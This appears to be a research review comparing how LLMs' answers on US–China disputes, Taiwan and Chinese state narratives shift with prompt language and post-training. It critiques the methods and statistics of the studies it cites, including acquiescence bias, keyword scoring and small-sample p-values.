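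Several studies come close to this test, but none states the reader's nationality in Chinese while holding the script fixed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave models surveys about values and morality, varying the language and whether the model was told that it came from China. Each change separately made the answers more like those of Chinese participants. This suggests that language can affect answers beyond the effect of a stated identity, but the study varied the model's identity, not the reader's.

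Ko told a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which others had edited to stop it refusing questions, that its user was in Taiwan. The gap between simplified and traditional characters on questions about Taiwan fell from 0.35 to 0.02. But the same instructions also stated that Taiwan is a sovereign state and told the model not to present Beijing's claims as fact, so the gap may have narrowed because of those statements rather than the user's location.

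The closest test of a stated nationality is *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026). They gave seven open models descriptions of invented war crimes and other violations of international law, and asked them to classify the act, rate its severity, or argue for one side. The countries came from 16 real pairs of rivals, including China and Taiwan. The user was presented as a law student from either the accused country or the victim country. An LLM judge that couldn't see the user's nationality then compared the two answers.

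Abboud and colleagues scored each pair of answers +1 if the difference favoured the user's own country, −1 if it favoured the other country, and 0 otherwise. The four US and European models averaged only 0.03 to 0.05, and none of these results was statistically significant. The largest average, and the only significant one, was 0.12 for the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B.

The prompts were in English, and a legal analysis of an invented crime gives a model less opportunity to flatter the user than "Tell me about Taiwan" does. But the Western models barely changed their answers even when users stated their nationality, so a nationality inferred from the script seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in NVIDIA's model.

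## Models of 2026 on US–China disputes and the status of Taiwan

A favourability rate shows which of two answers is more favourable to China, but not whether either one supports China's position. Two tests of newer models instead scored each answer separately. The first covered seven disputes between the US and China, and all 11 models moved towards China's position in Mandarin. The second consisted of ten questions about Taiwan, and two OpenAI models got perfect scores in both Chinese and English.

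### When agreement looks like an opinion

If a chatbot agrees that a US promise to defend Taiwan would keep the Taiwan Strait stable, it may hold that view, or it may simply tend to agree with any statement. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence and check for it by also asking about the opposite statement. If the chatbot also agrees that the promise would make the strait less stable, its first answer is weak evidence of its views on Taiwan.

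*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tested in English, German and Polish tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025, revised June 2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues dealt with both tendencies by asking about each statement and its reverse. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their Taiwan statement is that a formal US commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reverse swaps "preserve" and "undermine".

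The model chooses from four options: strongly agree (+2), agree (+1), disagree (−1) and strongly disagree (−2). For the reverse statement, the team flips the sign. Positive scores then always favour the US and negative scores always favour China. Three invented models show how this works:

| Invented model | "Mostly preserves stability" | "Mostly undermines stability" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
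| Agrees with everything | Agree: +1 | Agree: −1 | 0 |
| Takes the US side | Agree: +1 | Strongly disagree: +2 | +1.5 |
| Takes China's side | Disagree: −1 | Agree: −1 | −1 |

On three of the seven topics, the first statement favours China, so the team flips the sign of its score and leaves the score for the reverse statement unchanged. The first statement on the South China Sea, for example, is that China's claims rest more on legitimate rights than on unlawful expansion.

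An average of 0 is ambiguous because a model can get it by refusing, by giving a balanced answer in its own words, or by agreeing equally with both statements.

The paper's best-known example of the method compares Mistral Small, from France, with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus. It presents only Qwen as leaning towards China, and wrongly presents the two as equally prone to agreeing. The claim about agreement is based on the "swing", half the difference between the scores for a statement and its reverse, which averages 0.22 for both models. But the paper's figures for raw agreement, on the same scale from −2 to +2, are +1.22 for Mistral and −0.54 for Qwen, so Mistral usually agreed and Qwen disagreed more often than it agreed. The averaged swing hides this because agreeing counts as pro-US on four topics and pro-China on three, so the swings have opposite signs and largely cancel. The mistake does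 not affect the stance scores, which are what matter for comparing languages.

### How far the 11 models moved

Guey and colleagues tested eleven models. Five were from the US: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and xAI's Grok 4.3. The others were Mistral Small and five Chinese models, from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba, MiniMax and the developer of GLM. The topics were Taiwan, tariffs, the South China Sea, Xinjiang, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad), restrictions on advanced chips, and alternatives to the US dollar.

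The team asked about every statement and its reverse 64 times in each language, varying the phrases before and after it. With 11 models, 7 topics, 2 versions and 2 languages, this produced 19,712 responses. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters.

About 92% of the responses could be scored automatically. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the models tested, judged almost all the rest. This overlap probably made little difference, since a Chinese-built judge gave the same label 97.9% of the time.

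All 11 models moved towards China in Mandarin, by 0.837 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.06). This was almost as large as the estimated difference between US and Chinese developers, 0.867 points. The shifts ranged from 0.49 for Mistral Small to 1.32 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. Seed's shift was the largest mainly because it declined to take sides in English but usually took China's side in Mandarin.

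Averaging the paper's scores over the seven topics shows where the US models stood in each language:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.77 | +0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.69 | +0.12 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.51 | −0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | +0.36 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.00 | −0.57 |
| Average of the five US models | +0.47 | −0.23 |
| Average of the five Chinese models | −0.22 | −1.27 |

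The US models leaned moderately towards the US in English and slightly towards China in Mandarin, about as much as the Chinese models did in English. But Claude and GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the US in both languages.

A score of zero on this scale does not mean that an answer is accurate or fair. For example, many American economists would reject the scale's statement that US tariffs do more to protect economic security than to disrupt global trade, and the scale would count them as pro-China.

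Other tests use different criteria. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test by the company Vals AI that uses hundreds of open questions in several languages. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively by the standards of Western liberal democracy, or sides with state authority on what ought to happen. Under that definition, an answer criticising US tariffs would count only if it also matched an official Chinese position.

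### Which disputes divide the models

The results differ greatly between topics. The next table shows the average for the five US models in each language. The last column shows how much more pro-US they were than the five Chinese models, averaged over both languages.

| Topic | US models, English | US models, Mandarin | Gap between US and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | +0.75 | +0.89 | 1.50 |
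| Xinjiang | +0.70 | −0.32 | 1.18 |
| South China Sea | +0.79 | −0.50 | 1.08 |
| Belt and Road | +0.91 | −0.46 | 0.95 |
| Advanced chips | +0.78 | +0.97 | 0.84 |
| Tariffs | +0.15 | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Alternatives to the dollar | −0.81 | −1.23 | 0.14 |

The developer's country affected answers most on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, where China claims sovereignty or objects to foreign interference. It had little effect on answers about the dollar. Models from both countries mostly described China's search for alternatives to the currency as legitimate diversification, not as a threat to the world economy.

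When asked in Mandarin, the US models on average switched from siding with the US to siding with China on the South China Sea, Xinjiang and the Belt and Road, but became slightly more pro-US on Taiwan and chips. On Taiwan, Claude's score rose from 0.94 to 1.26 and Grok's from 1.01 to 1.70, while the other three models' scores fell by 0.07 to 0.14.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) found that language had the strongest effect on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the developer's country better predicted answers on issues related to the US. The results for Xinjiang and the South China Sea fit this pattern, but the US models' answers on Taiwan don't. This may be because the Taiwan statement is really about American defence policy, although answers did shift on the tariffs and Xinjiang statements, which also concern US policy.

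Part of the change in scores between English and Mandarin comes from models expressing the same view more strongly. Grok's Mandarin answers were more extreme in both directions, from +1.76 on chips to −1.79 on the South China Sea. On the dollar, GPT-5.3-chat went from −1.00 in English to −1.50 in Mandarin, which means it chose a "strongly" option more often. A preference for stronger options cannot explain Grok's move from +1.12 to −1.63 on the Belt and Road, because the score changed sign, meaning that Grok switched sides.

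Asking about the reverse statement also does not remove every effect of acquiescence. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.00 in Mandarin on tariffs, the Belt and Road and the dollar, although it never refused or answered neutrally on those topics. It must have agreed with both versions about equally or rejected both, and its high rate of agreement elsewhere suggests that it agreed. Its English score on the Belt and Road was +1.23, so the drop to zero counts as a move towards China even though the model may only have become more inclined to agree with any statement.

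Guey and colleagues argue that extra "yes" answers in Mandarin cannot explain the shift. They are right about any movement past zero, because equal agreement with both statements can pull an average to zero but no further. For models that started on the US side, however, extra "yes" answers could explain some of the movement toward zero.

The test has many responses but only one statement and its reverse per topic. Repeating the same question 64 times measures a model's answer to that question precisely, but does not show how it would answer a different question about Xinjiang. The confidence interval describes variation between the 11 models and does not account for the possibility that seven other statements would have produced a larger or smaller shift.

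Translation matters more when there are so few statements. The team translated each one in both directions and had people resolve the differences, but some remain. The English statement about the dollar uses the phrase "destabilizing challenge" to the global economy, while the Chinese uses 破坏性冲击, which is closer to "destructive shock". A model could reject the Chinese statement only because its wording is harsher. Comparing simplified with traditional characters largely avoids this problem.

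### Is it Mandarin or any language other than English?

Models may express weaker or less American views in any language other than English, because so much of their training text is in English. To test this, Guey and colleagues gave all 11 models the same statements in Portuguese, 32 times each, and collected another 4,928 responses.

The average shift from English was 0.12 towards China, about one seventh of the shift in Mandarin. Eight of the 11 models moved in that direction, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.03). Switching away from English may therefore have a small effect of its own, but most of the shift in Mandarin is specific to that language.

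Portuguese is a reasonable but not perfectly neutral control. Most of its speakers live in Brazil, which, like China, belongs to the BRICS group, so Portuguese text may be more favorable to alternatives to the dollar than English text is. If so, the effect of simply switching from English to another language is smaller than 0.12.

The comparison also cannot separate the possible causes of the Mandarin shift. Chinese state media, other Chinese writing, adjustment to a presumed Chinese reader, and any language-dependent country preferences that developers add in post-training would all affect Mandarin far more than Portuguese.

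In a test on disputes between Japan and China, chatbots' answers also matched Beijing's official position most often in Chinese. 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, reports that the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, tested nine models in August 2026, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. It asked them about 15 diplomatic and security issues in three languages, ten times each, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. The answers matched Beijing's position 16.8% of the time in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese.

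These averages combine Chinese and Western models. Some models almost never gave Beijing's answer, while others gave it more than 60% of the time in Chinese. The Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek had high rates, and the US models differed considerably. Refusals can also affect these rates. In Chinese, Kimi denied serious human rights violations in Xinjiang nine times out of ten, while in Japanese and English it refused to answer all ten times.

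Acquiescence, a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question, can also skew a yes-or-no test. One question was whether the Japanese prime minister Takaichi Sanae's view of history shows a revival of militarism, and "yes" counted as Beijing's position. 陳 does not mention any questions for which "no" counted as Beijing's position. If a model answers "yes" more readily in Chinese, its rate of agreement with Beijing could rise on such questions without any change in its position on Japan.

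The models in this test cited web pages, and in Chinese, 22.0% of these came from China's national web domain, .cn. Even in English, 690 of the 8,471 sources were Chinese state and party media, while only 99 were from Japan's 19 main newspapers, news agencies and broadcasters. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from search results rather than from what a model learned in training, a cause that the US–China test did not examine.

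### Ten questions about Taiwan

Ko tested 17 models in English and traditional Chinese in February 2026 and got less uniform results. The ten questions included whether Taiwan is a country, which country it belongs to, who its president is, and what its capital and national day are.

A reference to Taiwan's elected leaders or institutions could be enough to acknowledge its self-government, as a pass required. The forbidden phrases included "inalienable part" and "One China principle", and evasions such as "this topic is sensitive" also failed. These are the scores of the US and French models:

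| Model | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 7 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |

Together, the 11 models passed 85 of 110 questions in Chinese and 91 in English. Six did worse in Chinese, two did better and three scored the same. If language made no difference and each of the eight unequal scores was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The Western models' results lean in the expected direction but are compatible with no language shift.

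Ko sees signs of improvement in newer models, citing GPT-5.2's perfect score and the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 18 of its 20 questions across the two languages, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 14. GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.2, also had a perfect score.

According to the paper's summary, 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, all except the two with perfect scores. However, the results table shows a difference between languages for only 12. Of the other three, Llama 3.3 70B passed and failed the same questions in both languages, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1, failed every question in both.

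### Chinese models that did worse in English

Three Chinese models passed more questions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, Qwen 2.5 72B passed three and two, and Kimi K2.5 passed two and one. Ko suggests that their developers may have tuned the English answers to spread Beijing's views abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

DeepSeek Chat has the largest gap, so it offers the best evidence for the idea. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. The paper reports a p-value of 0.046 from McNemar's test, which compares how many disagreements go each way. That is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

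That calculation uses an approximation that is unreliable for such small numbers. The exact value is easy to work out. If language made no difference, each disagreement would be as likely to favour Chinese as English, like the toss of a coin. The chance that all four favour Chinese is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The chance that all four favour English is the same. So the two-sided p-value is:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

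A gap this lopsided would appear by chance in one out of eight such models. Five disagreements in the same direction would still give a p-value of 0.0625, so a model would need at least six to reach significance, if none went the other way. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, which each had two disagreements, the exact p-value is 0.5, while the paper reports 0.157. With ten questions, the test can detect only very large differences in a single model.

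The other two Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Kimi K2.5, provide even less evidence. Each differed on three questions, two in one direction and one in the other.

The Chinese questions were in traditional characters, so the models may have drawn more on Taiwanese writing. This is a simpler explanation than propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ko's October paper cites a result from the benchmark on which the February test is based, in which Kimi K3, a later model, passed all ten questions in traditional characters and only one in simplified. A similar difference in the earlier models would make their Chinese answers look better than their English ones even if no one had specially tuned the English answers.

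### What counts as a pass

Ko, a legislator in Taiwan, treats the island's sovereignty as established. Most governments have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and an answer that calls its legal status disputed could fail even if it describes the dispute correctly. The first question asks the model to introduce Taiwan "as a country", which assumes the answer to the second question, whether Taiwan is a country.

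Ko scored the answers and had a second person check the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models tested, and it also helped design and run the test, analyse the results and write the paper. Ko lists this as a possible source of bias and recommends that others repeat the work with an assistant from a different company.

A program that searches for forbidden phrases can't easily tell whether an answer endorses a claim, attributes it to Beijing or denies it. In October, Ko checked 1,152 new answers against two keyword lists from this family of tests. One was the February benchmark's list with some additions. An AI assistant then classified the failures by how each answer used the phrase.

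The lists worked well for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, since 206 of its 211 failed answers stated Beijing's position as the model's own. But 64 of the 89 failed answers from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt did not state it that way, and most of these attributed the claim to the Chinese government. Across all the models, 16 answers failed only because they used a forbidden phrase while denying that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic. Ko writes that the criticism also applies to the February test.

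In the Western models' failures in February, Beijing's viewpoint appeared more often in Chinese than in English. An answer that attributes that viewpoint to Beijing, as in "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China", has not adopted it. Some of the failures may therefore be accurate summaries of the dispute, and the scores could overstate how often Western models side with Beijing on Taiwan.

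### Why a general shift and perfect scores can both be right

One model, GPT-4o-mini, was included in both tests. It passed all ten of Ko's questions in both languages, but its average score across the seven US–China disputes fell from +0.77 in English to +0.27 in Mandarin. Its Taiwan score barely changed, from +1.02 to +0.91. The larger shifts were on topics Ko did not ask about, such as the South China Sea, where its score fell from +1.50 to −0.19.

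The other US models also show little sign of a consistent shift on Taiwan in the larger test. The test did not include GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat fell from +0.62 to +0.48 on Taiwan, while its average across all topics fell from +0.36 to −0.31. A test limited to Taiwan could easily miss a much stronger shift on other topics.

The two tests also differ in sensitivity. The scale from −2 to +2 records a change from "strongly agree" to "agree", while the pass/fail test records only whether an answer meets the criteria. Suppose a model describes Taiwan in English as a democracy with its own government and army, and in Chinese adds a long account of Beijing's claim. If the Chinese answer still acknowledges Taiwan's self-government and avoids the forbidden phrases, both answers pass, so a perfect score can hide this difference. Questions about the capital or the president's name are even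 less likely to reveal a difference, because the answer hardly depends on political opinion.

The studies also differed in script, as Guey and colleagues used simplified characters and Ko used traditional ones. When asked about Taiwan in traditional characters, NVIDIA's model answered much as it did in English.

Claude and Grok moved towards the US position on Taiwan even in simplified characters, so script does not explain everything. But their statement was about an American defence commitment, not Beijing's set phrase that Taiwan is part of China. GPT-5.2's perfect score therefore does not show how it would answer the same ten questions in simplified characters.

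## Models compared before and after post-training

If pretraining text makes a model more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese, the difference between languages should exist before post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven open models before and after post-training and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. This is the main challenge to the training-data explanation, but their conclusion is about which countries a model favours. Their results on the language of the question are much less clear.

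### Two countries, two questions

The seven models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their developers have released a base and a chat version of each. The three Western models are Mistral 7B from France, and Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 8B from the US. The four Chinese models are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu's GLM 4 9B.

Bladon and Bent used 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, while the other country calls the intrusion deliberate. The researchers filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and gave the models the scenarios in English, French and Chinese.

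The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, because a model might favour whichever country comes first or whichever one is defending itself. They also asked which country in each scenario acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. The main results use the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed in this way. A looser rule that kept 75 scenarios gave effects in the same direction.

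Base models often don't answer questions properly, so the researchers did not rely on written answers. They labelled the two countries A and B and read off the probability that the model's next token would be either letter. From these they calculated the log-odds:

China score = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

A score of 0 means no preference. A score of +1 means the model prefers China at odds of about 2.7 to 1, since e¹ ≈ 2.7, and −1 means the same odds against China.

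### Post-training changed which countries the models favoured

In English, six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, a range Bladon and Bent describe as near neutral. That description fits Qwen's −0.15, which could easily be due to chance, but −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China. The seventh, GLM, scored −1.47. Bladon and Bent treat it separately because it behaved unlike the others and may already have been trained on example instructions.

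Post-training changed Qwen the most, from −0.15 to +2.91, which is odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. All three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04 points, with Llama ending at −0.96, Gemma at −1.01 and Mistral at −2.77. Among the other Chinese models, Baichuan rose from −0.25 to +0.17 and GLM from −1.47 to −0.10, while Yi fell from −0.47 to −0.72.

Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction expected from their developer's home country. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. A second test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p = 0.032. The six include GLM, although the researchers doubt that its base version is a true base model. Without GLM, five of six models fit the pattern, and the chance of such a split rises to 22%.

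Qwen's preference also depended on the opponent. The score was +4.39 when China faced Japan and +4.34 against the US, but only +0.78 against Indonesia. The bias extended to invented countries, so memorised facts about real conflicts can't fully explain it. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and disfavoured the English-sounding "Bretherland", while Mistral did the opposite.

Qwen's preference for China was much weaker in its written answers than odds of 18 to 1 suggest. When the researchers let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen chose China only about half the time, because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. The probabilities behind its choices still favoured China, but the score fell from +2.91 to +0.84.

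The study cannot show whether any developer intended these changes. Training a model to be helpful or harmless could, as a side effect, change how favorably it portrays countries. Chinese developers must restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes, but no one has shown a comparable rule requiring Western developers to make their models portray China unfavorably.

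### The language shift was already there in the base models

A model that becomes more critical of China in every language shows no language shift. To find one, the English score has to be subtracted from the Chinese score. A positive number in this table means that the model was more favourable to China in Chinese:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.60 | +2.64 |
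| Llama 3 8B | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.13 | −0.99 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 9B | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Average | +0.32 | +0.52 |

All seven base models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese. The average shift was small, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into about 58–42. But if language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only 1.6% of the time. That calculation assumes the models are independent, but they all received the same translations, so a translation that happened to favour China could have shifted them all.

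The average shift was slightly larger after post-training, but the models varied so much that the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they cannot claim post-training generally amplifies the shift. They trace much of the preference between countries to post-training, but they do not show that the language shift starts there.

But the average may hide a difference between Western and Chinese developers. The shift grew in all three Western models and shrank or reversed in three of the four Chinese ones. In the Western models, it seems to have grown because post-training lowered English scores more than Chinese ones. Mistral's English score fell by 2.04 points and its language shift grew by the same amount, so its Chinese score hardly changed. In Llama and Gemma, the Chinese score fell much less than the English one.

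Western post-training could therefore widen the gap by making a model more critical of China mainly in English. That could happen if companies correct their models mostly in English, even if no one trains them to please Chinese readers. But three models are too few to establish the pattern, and Mistral's scores are unreliable.

Political training in English can also carry over to other languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used only English examples to move two models to the left or right. The models' opinions changed almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Post-training can therefore change a model's opinions without creating a gap between languages. It is uncertain whether this holds for Chinese, because Chinese shares far fewer tokens with English than the other four languages do.

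### Why the base models may only look neutral

The test works only if a model gives most of its probability to the letters A and B. Most of the models did, after some corrections for differences in how they format answers, but Mistral did not. Its base version gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.0004 in English, so its score describes a tiny part of what it might have written. The chat version gave them 0.09 in English and 0.58 in Chinese. Some of Mistral's large shift between languages may therefore come from a change in how it answers rather than in which country it favors. Its China score also rose by 1.13 in French, so not all of the change is specific to Chinese.

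Without Mistral, the language shift averages 0.28 for the base models and 0.16 for the chat models. This makes it even harder to argue that post-training generally increases the shift, although it does increase for Llama and Gemma.

Another weakness is that Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. A scenario that reads like a Xinhua report may lead a base model towards the judgement Xinhua would make, so the average base shift of 0.32 could partly reflect this style. A second translation in the style of a Taiwanese newspaper would show how much of the shift comes from the style.

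One of the study's checks suggests that style is not the only cause, at least for Mistral. When the researchers translated only the question from English, the chat model's score rose from −3.02 to −1.09. When they translated only the scenario, it rose to −0.03. They conclude that the scenario's language drives the effect, but translating the question alone produced almost two thirds of the full change.

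The choice of topics also limits what the study can show about the training-data explanation. The scenarios cover invented border clashes and cyber attacks and leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the Chinese state has spent years promoting its own account or deleting others. A base model may have no clear preference in these scenarios and still have learned from state media that the National People's Congress represents the people.

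Bladon and Bent accept that the base models may have preferences their test does not reveal, in which case post-training may have made existing preferences easier to measure instead of creating them. They consider this less likely for Qwen, whose base version almost always put its probability on A or B and still showed no preference. That is good evidence against a simple theory that a model trained on a lot of Chinese text will side with China on everything. It is weaker evidence about larger commercial models and about questions on the Chinese government.

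### What other studies found about the two stages

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found political leanings in the base model of OLMo 3, whose pre- and post-training data are both published. The study compared the model's positions on eight issues, including migration and welfare, with those in samples of the training documents. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though its answers were weaker and less consistent. Its positions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those in its pretraining data. The study covered only English, and a correlation across eight issues does not prove that the documents caused the positions.

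Some political differences that a model learns in pretraining also survive post-training. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that when a base model assigns low probability to a party's texts, its post-trained version tends to translate them less well, though translation quality is different from taking sides. In the Llama 2 experiment, all the versions received the same post-training, so the differences between their answers had to come from the text added in pretraining.

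Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, examined which part of post-training changes a model's opinions, a question that Bladon and Bent leave open. Developers usually train a base model first on example answers and then on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues trained several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models this way and measured their positions during training. The example answers caused most of the change, often very early in training. The second step usually changed little, because the two answers in a pair tend to express similar values in standard datasets.

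A small Llama model's answers about immigration became much more neutral after training on English WildChat conversations, but more supportive of immigration after training on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written tasks. Neither collection was designed to teach a position on immigration. A developer could also accidentally change a model's answers about China this way, though the researchers did not test this.

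A bias that appears during post-training may have come from the pretraining of another model. Some developers post-train with a reward model, a program that scores answers, and build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models based on Llama and Gemma favored different values even when trained on the same ratings.

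In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models that can interpret images, mainly with pictures on topics such as Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests. Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds that a response would promote the Chinese government's account. The effect appeared in every model and was about the same size whatever the model's origin, although only two of the nine came from outside China. If each developer's post-training had created the effect, its size should have varied widely between developers.

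*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern shared across models on a wider range of topics. Eleven models from nine developers wrote about 14 subjects, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. Each model wrote texts arguing for a position, texts arguing against it, and neutral texts, and the paper measured which side the neutral texts resembled more. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The average of ten models also predicted how the eleventh would vary between languages and topics, with a correlation of 0.61.

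Both results fit a shared cause, such as similar web text in pretraining. But the models in *Clash of Languages* were also given the same translated prompts, which could have produced some of the pattern. Developers may also use similar post-training data, including answers written by one another's models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes a related problem: a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

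Pretraining and post-training probably both matter. Pretraining text can make a model's answers differ between languages, while post-training has a large effect on which countries the model favours overall and may widen or narrow the gap between languages. This would explain why Guey and colleagues found that US and Chinese models differed but all shifted towards China in Mandarin.

### Why answers about values change less

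A model that defends Beijing more when asked in Chinese does not necessarily adopt the values of people in China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compares how ten Chinese and ten American chat models, including three versions of Claude, answered two surveys with the answers of thousands of people in each country. One survey has 36 statements about morality, for example about loyalty and equality. The other has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are.

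The models, including those made in China, answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more acceptable than the Chinese participants did, and parents beating children as less acceptable. The main analysis of this survey excluded five models because they refused to answer some questions.

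The language of the survey made little difference. On the World Values Survey, the models' cosine similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. Using a group's own language raised the models' similarity to that group by only 0.04. On the morality survey, the gap was about 0.18 and the effect of language was 0.02. Telling a model that it was Chinese or American had similarly small effects.

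These results can be consistent with favourability rates of up to 88% because a favourability rate, unlike the cosine, doesn't depend on the size of each difference. A model could become slightly more favourable to China in almost every answer and still have values much closer to those of Americans.

The surveys also had no questions about the Chinese government. The researchers used only the ethics section of the World Values Survey, partly because Chinese answers to some questions on political systems were missing. Views on divorce or casual sex are the opinions of ordinary people, while a favourable description of the Party may come from state-written text. Waight and colleagues found that state wording is especially common in web documents about leaders and institutions. If state media causes the language shift, the shift should be strongest on the subjects the state writes about most.

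Post-training may also make answers about values more similar across languages. The researchers suggest that training models to avoid harm could make their answers more American, because the American participants gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and not hurting them, while the Chinese participants rated these only about average. They also mention the large share of English on the web and the possibility that Chinese developers train on the output of American models, but they did not test any of these explanations. Pretraining probably contributes too, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models learn to distinguish moral categories in pretraining and that post-training only adjusts them.

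The small effect of language on values is weak evidence that ordinary Chinese writing does not cause the whole shift on political questions. If models simply took on the opinions of Chinese speakers when answering in Chinese, their views on divorce and homosexuality should also move clearly towards those of the Chinese participants. However, people who write a lot online may have more liberal views on these subjects than the general population, and a model may draw less on their writing when it gives a number from 1 to 10 than when it describes the Communist Party in its own words.

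## How often the chatbots repeat false claims or refuse to answer

In tests that score each answer separately, Western chatbots repeat propaganda or false claims at rates from about 0.2% to 50%. The choice of questions explains more of this range than the language does.

### Propaganda in answers to general questions

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, compared OpenAI's o3-mini-high with DeepSeek-R1. Most of the team works at Taiwan AI Labs, which runs a platform that tracks online trolls. The researchers selected 1,200 of almost 120,000 Chinese-language news stories on that platform and had a language model turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. Both models answered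 every question in English, traditional Chinese and simplified Chinese.

GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of Chinese state propaganda: agreement with official narratives, one-sided choice of information, emotional appeals, the treatment of dissent, and slogans. A score of 1 on any of the five was enough to count the answer as propaganda. In a separate step, GPT-4o looked for negative portrayals of the US. The table shows the share of the 1,200 answers that it flagged:

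| Language | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.42% |
| Traditional Chinese | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% | 2.42% |
| Simplified Chinese | 4.83% | 6.83% | 0% | 5.00% |

The amount of propaganda depended far more on the language of the question than on the developer's country. GPT-4o flagged propaganda in two of o3-mini-high's answers in English and 58 in simplified Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the counts were one and 82. On international relations, o3-mini-high's propaganda rate was zero in English and 16.67% in simplified Chinese. Only DeepSeek-R1 portrayed the US negatively.

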